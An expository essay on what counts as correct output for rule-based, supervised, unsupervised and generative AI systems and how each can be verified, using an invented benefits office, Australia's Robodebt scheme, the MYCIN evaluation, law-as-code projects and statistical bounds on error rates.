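# What counts as correct output in different kinds of AI, and how it can be verified

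## What it means to call an AI system's output correct

The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025), in their guide to testing AI systems, define an AI system as an engineered system whose outputs (forecasts, recommendations, decisions, content) serve objectives set by people. People call such an output correct for at least four reasons. It may follow a rule written beforehand. It may come from a system that errs rarely enough. It may reveal structure that exists in the data. Or it may simply be acceptable, like a decent letter that could have been worded in many other ways and done as well.

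Each of these reasons needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one usually does very little to establish the others.

### Four kinds of system, four criteria

Imagine a benefits office, an invented one, that uses four kinds of AI.

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote, often after questioning experts or reading the law. At the invented office, such a program computes how much money each claimant is entitled to. The ISO/IEC testing guide counts an expert system's rules as an AI model, alongside models that learn from data, though some people would hesitate to call this AI.

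A supervised system learns from examples with recorded answers, called reference labels. The office trained a classifier on old claims, each labeled as misstating income or not, and the classifier now flags new claims that resemble the misstated ones.

An unsupervised system works on data without recorded answers and arranges it by some measure of similarity. The office runs a clustering program that groups similar enquiries from the public so managers can see what people are asking about.

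A generative system produces new text, images, code or actions, usually using a model trained on a very large number of examples. At the office, a language model writes the letters that give claimants the decision and the reasons for it.

| Criterion | What it compares the output with | Form of the verdict | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | A specification fixed before anyone sees the output | Pass or fail, for each output | The specification is wrong, or has a gap |
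| Statistical | Reference labels for a sample of cases | An error rate for the system on a stated population, above or below a limit | The labels are wrong, or real cases differ from the sample |
| Structural | Structure in the data, by a stated measure | A score, which means something only for a stated purpose | A good score for groups that nobody can use |
| Behavioural | A reference, a rubric, a policy or a judge | A grade or an acceptance, which many different outputs could earn | The judge rewards something other than quality |

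The rows line up roughly with the four kinds of system in the order given, but only roughly:

- Evaluators graded the advice of MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s, by expert opinion.
- A language model can write a mathematical proof that a proof checker then accepts or rejects mechanically.

One output can also be subject to more than one criterion. In a decision letter, the entitlement rules determine whether the sum of money is correct, while a judge (a person or model that grades outputs with no mechanical check) assesses whether the explanation is clear. How an output can be checked matters more here than the technology that produced it.

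### Specifications, oracles and the oracle problem

Kästner writes in his textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) that any talk of correctness raises the question "Correct with regard to what?" For conventional software, the ideal answer is a specification, which defines the permissible outputs for each input and is fixed before anyone sees the output. Software testers use the broader term "oracle" for whatever determines whether an output is correct. An oracle can be a specification, a label, a test, a proof checker, a person or another model.

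Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field, treat an oracle as a function *D*. Its input is a record *a* of what testers did to a system and what they observed in return. Its value is true if that behaviour is acceptable and false if it isn't. The function is partial, meaning that for some behaviours the oracle gives no verdict at all. (A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 in place of a flat yes or no.) Next to *D* they set an ideal oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer and which nobody can actually consult outside the most trivial cases. Its use is to define two virtues that a real oracle may have:

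$$\text{soundness: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{completeness: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. Suppose the fictional benefits office checks its letters with a script that accepts any letter containing the right sum of money. The script is complete, because every correct letter contains the right sum. It is far from sound, because it also accepts letters that give the right sum but an invented legal reason. A caseworker who rejects anything she can't trace line by line to the statute would make the opposite mistake and reject some correct letters. In general, real oracles can't be both sound and complete. Barr and colleagues allow for the philosophical position that a human oracle is right by definition, which would make correctness a subjective assessment. Anyone who grades letters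 by asking people whether they are good has moved some way towards that position.

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the reference label on a data item. That label is an answer somebody recorded, which may be wrong and is not the same as *G*.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect output when no oracle is both reliable and easy to use. Much of the research addressed the easier case, in which a formal specification exists. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 covered oracles built from formal specifications, and only 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle. The rest covered oracles based on indirect sources, such as an earlier version of the program, or on obvious faults, such as a crash. Yet according to the survey, most testers in industry had no formal specification and had to check outputs by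 hand.

Learned systems are almost always in that position, since people turn to machine learning when they can't write the specification. The survey also cites "non-testable programs", which people write to find out an answer they don't already have. The office's classifier is one of these, since the office wouldn't need it if it knew which claimants had misstated their income. An oracle does exist for the classifier, because an investigator can find out, but each claim takes some days. The grouping of enquiries probably has no single right answer.

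A claim of correctness should therefore name the oracle used to check it. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026), which deals with programs written by AI agents, makes this a rule. It allows the claim that a generated program *A* passes a named, reproducible oracle *V* for a given specification *S*, or *V*(*A*, *S*) = PASS, but never the claim that *A* is correct absolutely. The paper also warns against using the same language model, or a similar one, as both author and oracle, because the flaw that caused an error is likely to stop the model from detecting it. It recommends an oracle based on deterministic execution instead. This works for code, but such an oracle could not check most of what matters in the office's letters.

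### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones for the purpose. Kästner's example is a function that returns the date following a given date. If the specification requires the Gregorian calendar and the function passes every test, it is correct by that specification, but it is useless to a customer who needed the Hebrew calendar.

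The same thing can happen at the invented benefits office, with worse results. If the specification counts student loans as income but the statute does not, the entitlement program can match its specification on every claim and still underpay students with loans.

Kästner then argues that evaluating a learned model is entirely validation, because there is no specification to verify against and one can only ask whether the model fits the need. This seems right about individual outputs but slightly too strong about systems. Once an office has written down a limit on the error rate and the population it applies to, measuring the model against that limit is verification in the ordinary sense. Asking whether the limit was sensible, or whether the labels recorded the right thing, is validation. In *tl;dr*, Kang and Shaw (2024) describe a model that faithfully reproduces biased past human decisions.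 One could call its outputs correct relative to the training data, but they would still be unacceptable in a system that is supposed to decide fairly.

### A right output and an acceptable system

Whether an output is correct and whether the system is acceptable are different questions, though people often confuse them. For the date function, the answers are nearly the same, because one wrong date is a bug. A learned model can be acceptable even if some of its outputs are wrong. *Machine Learning in Production* points out that nobody would reject a cancer-detection model over a single misread scan. Developers also don't write tests that require a right answer on every image.

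The quality model for AI systems in ISO/IEC (2023) defines functional correctness as the *degree* to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. It adds that AI systems do not usually achieve functional correctness in all circumstances, and that some rate of error is normal for machine learning. The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, keeps the definition and the caveat about circumstances. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026.

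Suppose the hypothetical office accepts its classifier because it misjudges no more than 3 claims in 100, and that 40,000 claims arrive each year. The classifier can then misjudge up to 1,200 claims a year and stay within its limit. The 3 per cent figure doesn't show whether it judged a particular claim correctly. If it wrongly flags a claimant, only an inquiry into her own income can reveal the error. Nor do correct verdicts on individual claims show that a system is fit for use. A program that flagged nobody would be right about every honest claimant but useless to the office.

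The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), relies on this distinction. According to the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, a system does not have to be 100 per cent statistically accurate to comply with the legal principle of accuracy. But where an output is a guess about someone, the organisation should record it as a "statistically informed guess" so that no one takes it for a fact. The benefits office would record the flag as a reason to look at a claim, not as a finding that the claimant misstated her income.

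### Graded confidence or proof

How much correctness should anyone demand, then? Two senior software engineering researchers have recently given quite different answers.

In the July keynote address *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) builds on Michael Jackson's distinction between the world, where people have needs, and the machine that serves them. A requirement describes the need in the language of the world, and a specification describes the system in the language of the machine. The code in each component must meet its specification, the system as a whole must conform to its own, and the result must be fit for its purpose in the world. The system specification must also faithfully express the requirement. Shaw considers this particularly hard, because checking it takes knowledge of both the world and the machine, and people are bad at fully describing what they need.

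Her illustration is a computer-controlled chemical reactor, simplified from a case that Nancy Leveson described in 1986. The requirement was: "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The computer had just opened the catalyst valve when a fault occurred. The system engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean software values, including the valve setting. So the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. A proof that the code met the requirement as the programmers understood it would have succeeded.

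Shaw concludes that strict correctness is the wrong goal for most software. Much of what makes a system fit for use is tacit, specifications are incomplete and keep changing, and generative AI has a statistical foundation that cannot support hard guarantees. She proposes that developers choose the properties that matter for a given use, decide how much confidence each one needs, and reach that confidence at the lowest cost, using a record format she calls credentials. They need more confidence when a failure would do more harm or when a human is less likely to notice it in time. Kang and Shaw still think formal proof is worth the money where the consequences are grave and there is little oversight. They also cite a National Academies study that traced only 3 per cent of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems. The study predates AI-written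 code, so the proportion may not apply to it.

Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, comes at it from the opposite side. Being right most of the time is fine for reading medical images, where the alternative is an expert who also makes mistakes, and for translation, where the alternative may be understanding nothing. Professional software is different, in his view, because errors compound. He borrows a calculation from Edsger Dijkstra: if each of *N* modules is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole is correct with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. With *p* = 0.999 and a thousand modules,

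$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

and with five thousand modules the figure drops below 1 per cent.

Meyer proposes letting AI draft both the program and its formal specification, and using proof tools to check the program against the specification over many rounds of correction. This answers Shaw's worry about statistical foundations, since a proof is equally valid whether a person or a language model wrote the program. The calculation is less decisive, because it counts the whole system as wrong if any module is, and Shaw's point is that many failures cost less to handle than to prevent. Meyer also exempts casual software such as demos and small scripts. He concedes that writing formal requirements is as hard as programming, and that a model can now hallucinate in the specification as well as in the code.

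Experiments from the autumn of 2026 bear on that concession. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), strong models such as Claude Sonnet 5 produced verified code at consistently high rates when the researchers supplied a curated specification. Success was lower in nearly every comparison when the models had to work from their own specifications. The gap may not be due entirely to specification errors, because changing the specification also changes what has to be proved. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on programs known to be faulty, where a faithful specification ought to make verification fail. Of the three models tested, GPT-5.5 wrote specifications that failed the most programs, but the researchers classified only about a third of them as correct. Many of the others rejected the program for an unrelated reason. GPT-5.5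 is no longer a leading model, so the share may have risen since. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) shows, using control examples that the researchers wrote themselves, that a specification can score perfectly on its requirements for outputs even when its conditions on inputs exclude every input the program was supposed to handle.

Meyer's tools seem to work once a good specification exists, but getting one is still the main difficulty, and no proof tool can establish that a specification is what people meant. For the invented benefits office, proof looks worth the effort in the entitlement program because a mistake there changes someone's income, nobody rechecks each calculation, and the statute supplies most of the specification, though somebody still has to read the statute correctly. There is almost nothing for a prover to check in the clustering program. Its managers would benefit from knowing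 how far they can rely on the groups when they decide where to put staff.

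## Rule-based systems: output is correct if it follows the specification

Of the four systems in the invented benefits office, the entitlement program is the easiest to judge, because the office can write down beforehand what it should pay. Programmers often split such a specification into two parts. The precondition states which inputs the program has to handle, and the postcondition states what must hold of the output for each of them. With *P* for the precondition, *Q* for the postcondition and *f*(*x*) for the program's output on input *x*, the program is correct if

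$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

and if it also finishes on every input that satisfies *P*.

The fictional office pays 600 a month minus half of the claimant's income, but never less than zero. The precondition is that income is zero or more. The postcondition is that the payment equals 600 − income/2, or 0 if that figure is negative. A claimant with an income of 300 must then get 450, and a program that returns 451 is wrong. But if a clerk types −300 by mistake, which violates the precondition, the specification allows any output, including the 750 the formula gives. Preconditions therefore need as much scrutiny as postconditions.

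### Proofs, exhaustive checks and tests

A proof establishes the implication for all allowed inputs at once, even if there are infinitely many. An exhaustive check establishes it by running the program on each allowed input, which works only if there are few enough of them. Three yes-or-no conditions give 8 combinations and thirty give about a billion, which a computer can check, but a hundred give more than 10<sup>30</sup>, which is too many for any computer. A test checks a single input. A wrong output shows that the program is incorrect, but a right output doesn't guarantee that the program will handle the next input correctly.

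People often leave the proof to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. They use it to look for an allowed input whose output breaks the postcondition. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes checking encoded law this way, counts a property as proven when the solver reports that no such input exists.

The guarantee of correctness covers only the formula that somebody wrote. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a language model writes eligibility rules in a restricted language, and software compiles them into constraints for a solver. Each route to eligibility becomes a separate branch, so an applicant with a medical exemption qualifies regardless of the outcome of the branch for test results. The system gives the same answer on every run, but if the model left out a route, it would consistently refuse everyone who depended on that route.

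Tests can miss errors that cancel each other out. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax program from DeonticBench, a benchmark for legal reasoning. The law grants Alice, a taxpayer, a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father Bob, who is her dependent. The program counted Bob's exemption twice and omitted Alice's. The total was still the correct $4,000, and the benchmark's scorer accepted the resulting tax figure. A test with a taxpayer who has no dependents should expose the fault, since the program has no separate exemption for the taxpayer.

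### Checking rules against each other

The people who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s rarely had a full specification against which to prove them correct, but they could look for anomalies in how the rules fitted together. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines four such anomalies in logical terms. The definitions assume that experts in the field have listed which facts cannot be true together, such as a person being both an undergraduate and a graduate student.

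- Redundancy: deleting a rule would change no final conclusion, for any allowed input.
- Ambivalence, or conflict: some allowed input leads to conclusions that cannot hold together.
- Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to where it started, so the program could loop forever.
- Deficiency, or a gap: some allowed input leads to no final conclusion.

Suppose the invented office starts with just two rules. Rule 1 grants a claim if the claimant's income is under 1,000 and she is resident in the country. Rule 2 refuses a claim if her savings exceed 10,000. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight kinds of claimant, few enough to check them all by hand:

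| Income under 1,000 | Resident | Savings over 10,000 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | Granted by rule 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict: rule 1 grants, rule 2 refuses |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refused by rule 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refused by rule 2 |
| No | No | Yes | Refused by rule 2 |
| Yes | No | No | No rule applies |
| No | Yes | No | No rule applies |
| No | No | No | No rule applies |

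Both rules look sensible alone, yet together they settle only four of the eight cases.

In 1982, Stanford researchers developed the Rule Checker Program for a system that advised on chemotherapy. The program drew up tables much like this one and compared every pair of rules in a table, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* rules, or 11,175 for 150 rules. To find gaps, it checked every combination of values, which becomes impossible when a table has many conditions. Preece and colleagues point out that it looked for conflicts only between rules where one rule's conditions include the other's. CHECK, a later tool from Lockheed, reported a conflict only if the two rules had identical conditions. Neither program would find the conflict at the office, because the two rules involved have no condition in common.

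KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, started with the rules that need only input facts and then moved on to the rules that build on them. For each conclusion, it computed the smallest sets of input facts that lead to it, through any number of intermediate rules. These sets make the office's conflict easy to see, because granting requires a low income and residence, refusing requires high savings, and one person can have all three. KB-Reducer could find redundancy and conflict across chains of rules, but it did not check for gaps.

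Preece and colleagues insist that an anomaly is a sign of a probable error and may not be an actual error. The three gaps at the office are harmless if the program refuses every claim that no rule grants, and the conflict disappears if the law gives the savings rule priority. Some systems deliberately include a redundant general rule as a fallback for when a more specific one fails. An anomaly can also suggest the wrong repair. If one rule requires conditions A and B and another requires only A for the same conclusion, the first is redundant and could be deleted. But perhaps the author of the second rule forgot condition C, in which case the right repair is to add C and keep both rules. A tool can list the anomalies, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which are errors and how to fix them.

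*Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) notes that errors can also exist without any anomaly. There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to assign "grant" or "refuse" to the eight kinds of claimant, all free of conflicts and gaps, but at most one matches what the statute requires. Comparing the rules with each other will also never reveal that the office typed an income limit of 1,000 when the statute sets it at 1,200.

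### Robodebt: a wrong rule, faithfully executed

An error of this kind occurred on a national scale in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The official inquiry described the scheme's automation as a system of business rules that could only perform defined actions on the data it received (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

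That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), explained the method in the overview of its report, which the Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted. The Department of Human Services compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared. If the two differed, the system asked the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, which was often the whole financial year. The system raised a debt wherever the average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit.

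Invented numbers show what goes wrong. A woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, 26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Her employer gives the tax office the total and names the full year as the period. The system computes

$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

and assigns her 1,000 in each fortnight when she earned nothing. If benefit falls by half of any income above 200, the system finds an overpayment of 400 a fortnight, or 5,200 in total. A 10 per cent penalty, which the real scheme also charged, brings her debt to 5,720. She owes nothing.

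The arithmetic is right, and a programmer could have proved the program correct against the postcondition "fortnightly income equals the reported total divided by the number of fortnights". The Social Security Act 1991, however, bases entitlement on the income a person actually had in each fortnight. Averaged and actual income match throughout the period only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. According to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Professor Whiteford analysed government data for the commission and found that hardly any recipients who earned money had completely stable earnings.

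Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, whereas from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week. The commission reports that by late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The system also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. Fixing all the bugs would not have changed the debt of the woman in the example.

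In late 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, examined the business rules and concluded in April 2017 that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". He chose not to address in his report whether averaging had any basis in law, but ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

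The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of 1.751 billion. Prime Minister Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Compensation is still under way, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records a further 475 million dollars, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. The commission's 57 recommendations include asking agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The Ombudsman's review suggests that access alone isn't enough, but this seems the right remedy for this kind of failure, provided the experts check the rules against the statute.

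### MYCIN: rules without an agreed right answer

Lawyers could say that Robodebt's rule departed from the statute. MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for severe infections, used rules that drew on the experience of specialists. Its builders could check that it applied these rules as written, but no comparable document defined the right treatment for a given patient.

The MYCIN team called the program correct if it agreed with experts, even if both later proved to be mistaken. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by members of the team, rejects two other standards. One was to compare MYCIN's advice with the bacterium that the laboratory eventually identified. But that might be a rare organism that no expert would have expected, and it would be odd to call the advice wrong for missing it. The other was to judge the advice by what happened to the patient, but some patients die despite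 the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong one.

In two early studies, experts approved about 75 per cent of its advice. The team had hoped for 90 per cent and was disappointed. But the experts knew they were grading a computer, and some seemed to mark it down for that reason. Also, no one knew how well a human specialist would have scored.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) fixed both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions, who didn't know that one prescriber was a program, then rated all ten prescriptions for each case,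 in random order and a uniform format. They wrote down their own choice first, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases, out of 10, that a majority accepted | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
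| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, which with ten cases is not evidence that it was better. Yu and colleagues' statistical test for the whole group rejected only the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, and the student's score alone makes that hypothesis unlikely. The data support little more than their own conclusion that MYCIN compared favourably with the specialists.

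It would be a mistake to read 65 per cent as meaning that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. In one case of meningococcal meningitis it prescribed penicillin. Four of the eight evaluators had chosen penicillin too. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time, on average. Individual evaluators weren't entirely consistent either: in 22 instances one of them rated identical treatments for the same patient differently. (Some had apparently taken the doses into account, against instructions.)

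The MYCIN evaluation was a behavioural test, even though MYCIN was a rule-based system. Evaluators judged the prescriptions and could accept several different ones. MYCIN's score was meaningful only in comparison with the scores of people judged by the same evaluators. Checking MYCIN's rules for anomalies could have revealed contradictions and gaps, but not whether to prescribe one drug or two.

### Law written as code

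The binary criterion ought to work best for tax and benefit rules, because a legislature has already written most of the specification. Several governments are trying to express such rules as programs. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began a programme called Better Rules in 2018, Denmark has required new legislation to suit digital administration since the same year, and the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language for statutes. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage. Each piece of Catala code stands beside the passage of law it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two. Like statutes, Catala programs can state a general rule and then list exceptions. A programmer could use that structure to state that the savings rule at the invented office overrides the income rule, which would remove the conflict.

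The usual way to verify such a program is to compare its answers with those of an official source. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, lists several examples. Mlang, a compiler for the French income tax code, reproduced all 476 usable test cases that lawyers had written for 2018. A Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator, and the comparison also revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another platform for encoding law.

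Comparing only the final answer can miss errors that cancel out, as with Alice and Bob. *Law And Order* (2026) therefore checks programs for tax forms cell by cell. Each test case gives the expected value of every cell, the software computes the cells in turn, and the procedure corrects cell functions. This kind of check would reveal both the missing allowance and the double-counted father if they had separate cells.

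*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a related check, which tests official explanations for decisions against encoded rules for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. In its example, the agency ended a single person's benefits because their income was above the limit. The hearing record shows earnings of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082, so the stated reason fits the rule. But the check takes the income figures as inputs and would not have flagged an averaged income.

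None of these methods accounts for the possibility that the program's author misread the law, or that the law has more than one reasonable reading. Bae mentions a study in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act and produced different versions unless they had first agreed on key terms. Language models also diverge. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine of them turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. The researchers matched the corresponding conditions and used a solver to find every combination of facts on which two trees gave different verdicts. Even trees with nearly the same structure disagreed on many cases. The models split about evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using AI to categorise people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators are also divided. Without assuming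 which version is right, the method turns the disagreements into short factual scenarios for a lawyer to decide, which is probably the most useful thing software can do at that point.

Bae compares a program's output with what happened in practice. The test bed covers 10,901 cases in which a listed Korean company stated in its annual report whether it was a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Deciding this takes at least five provisions. One of the most important, which is easy to overlook, is a transitional clause from 2015, when Korea changed its size limits. It let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding this clause to Bae's encoding raised its agreement with the companies' statements from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent. The statements also provide evidence on the disputed question of whether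 those companies got a further grace period after March 2018. Bae's reading is that they did not, and the statements fitted it in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings give different results.

That evidence is useful because it comes from people who had no part in writing the program, but it shows what people do in practice, which may differ from what the law requires. Companies can misstate their status, and officials can apply the law wrongly for years. For example, a correct encoding of Australia's Social Security Act would have looked faulty if someone had checked it against the debts the government was raising in 2017.

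Some legal conditions cannot be encoded because they require judgement. Bae also examined German rules on the minimum number of procedures that a hospital site must perform to be entitled to carry them out. A program can check whether a site meets the minimum, but whether a site below it is entitled can depend on whether health insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of sites below the minimum that were entitled rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A program could record the insurers' decision and check that they made it on time, but a person would have to judge whether the doubts were justified.

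## Supervised models: correctness as an error rate

The hypothetical benefits office can measure how often its classifier's answers differ from those investigators recorded. It has no specification for the classifier's flags, because no statute describes what a claim with misstated income looks like.

In supervised machine learning, "error" means the gap between the model's answer and a desired answer already on record, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. Developers use this gap to adjust the model during training and later to grade it. In *Loss*, a history of the idea, Campolo (2025) contrasts this meaning with an older one from astronomy, in which error was the distance between a set of measurements and an unknown true value.

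### Risk and the smallest possible error

A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model *f* is its expected loss on a stated population *D* of inputs *x* and right answers *y*:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(f(x), y)].$$

With the simple loss, risk is the probability that the model gets a randomly drawn case wrong. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would take the right answer for every case in the population, including claims that nobody has made yet. The office can calculate the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a test set of *n* cases:

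$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The model must not have trained on the test cases, since it could score perfectly by memorising them. The same classifier can also have a much higher error rate for self-employed claimants than for employees, so an error rate is incomplete without the population it applies to.

Some risk may be unavoidable. Suppose 100 claims are identical in every field that the classifier receives, and 30 of them misstate income. The best any model can do is clear all 100 and be wrong about 30. If *η*(*x*) is the share of misstated claims among those with input *x*, the smallest achievable risk is

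$$R^* = \mathbb{E}\,[\min(\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x))],$$

which statisticians call the Bayes error. More training examples can't reduce it. An extra field such as a payroll record can, because it may separate claims that used to look identical. In practice *η* is unknown, so an office with a 4 per cent error rate can't easily tell whether it has a poor model or a hard task.

### Probably approximately correct

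In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of what it means to learn a rule from examples, which his field now calls "probably approximately correct" learning. Someone chooses two small numbers, *ε* and *δ*. Given enough random examples, the learning procedure must, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, produce a rule whose risk is at most *ε*. (Valiant also required the computation to be feasible.)

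"Approximately" refers to *ε*, because even when learning succeeds, the rule may be wrong in a small share of cases. "Probably" refers to *δ*, because the examples may happen to be unrepresentative, and the rule could then be much worse. The probability is about the draw of the examples, not whether a particular answer is right.

The 256 ways of granting or refusing benefit to eight kinds of claimant show how many examples this takes. Suppose one of the 256 is right, and a program picks any rule that fits *m* randomly chosen claims with known answers. A rule with risk above *ε* fits one random claim with probability below 1 − *ε*, and all *m* with probability below (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−*εm*</sup>. There are fewer than 256 such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the claims is below 256*e*<sup>−*εm*</sup>. This is no more than *δ* if

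$$m \ge \frac{\ln 256 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With *ε* and *δ* both at 0.05, 171 claims are enough. But if one kind of claimant makes up only 1 per cent of the population, the chosen rule can be wrong about every one of them and still be approximately correct.

The same calculation is of little use for a large model. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each could take 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> forms, and the formula would require about 444 million examples. Real networks often do well with far fewer, so developers usually skip the calculation and test the finished model on new cases.

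### How a test result becomes a claim

Testing a finished model is easier to analyse because there is only one rule to consider. Wassily Hoeffding published the standard inequality in 1963. For *n* independent test cases from the stated population, and any margin *t*,

$$P\big(|\hat{R} - R| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}},$$

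or 0.0136 for 10,000 cases. The measured error is then within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95 per cent confidence. The confidence belongs to the procedure: if many people each drew their own test set, at least 95 per cent of them would get a range that contains the true error.

Suppose the office's classifier gets 300 of 10,000 test claims wrong, a measured error of 3 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality then supports the conclusion that the true error is between 1.6 and 4.4 per cent, so the test does not establish that the classifier meets the office's limit of 3 per cent. To establish that with this method, the measured error would have to be about 1.6 per cent or less. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds whatever the true error is. The usual approximation for proportions gives a margin of only about 0.3 points here, compared with 1.4. With either method,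 halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

When the model makes no errors on the test, a direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. A model with true error rate *F* gets *n* independent cases right with probability (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 3,000 cases, this probability falls to 5 per cent when *F* is about 0.1 per cent, so 3,000 error-free cases support that value as an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the 95 per cent bound is roughly 3/*n*. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of over 2 per cent from the same test.

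These figures depend on how the office ran its test. Ten nearly identical claims from one employer carry less information than ten independent ones. Choosing the best of 100 models by their scores on the same 10,000 claims widens the Hoeffding margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points, because one of them may have scored well by luck. The figures also depend on the labels being right and on next year's claims resembling this year's. For a language model that samples its answers, the error rate would also have to be an average over repeated answers to the same question.

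### Failures too rare to test for

The 3/*n* rule also shows where testing stops being practical. A software architect for driver-assistance systems, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), aims for a failure rate of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, or one failure per 100 million hours. Supporting that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or 34,000 years. A thousand cars running day and night would need 34 years, and a single failure would raise the total needed to about 474 million hours.

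Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot establish such rates. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli explain that software fails at random because its inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, even though it doesn't wear out and is either right or wrong by its specification for any given input. If each input has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The statistical criterion can therefore apply to a rule-based program as well as a learned one. For a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years on average to produce their first failure.

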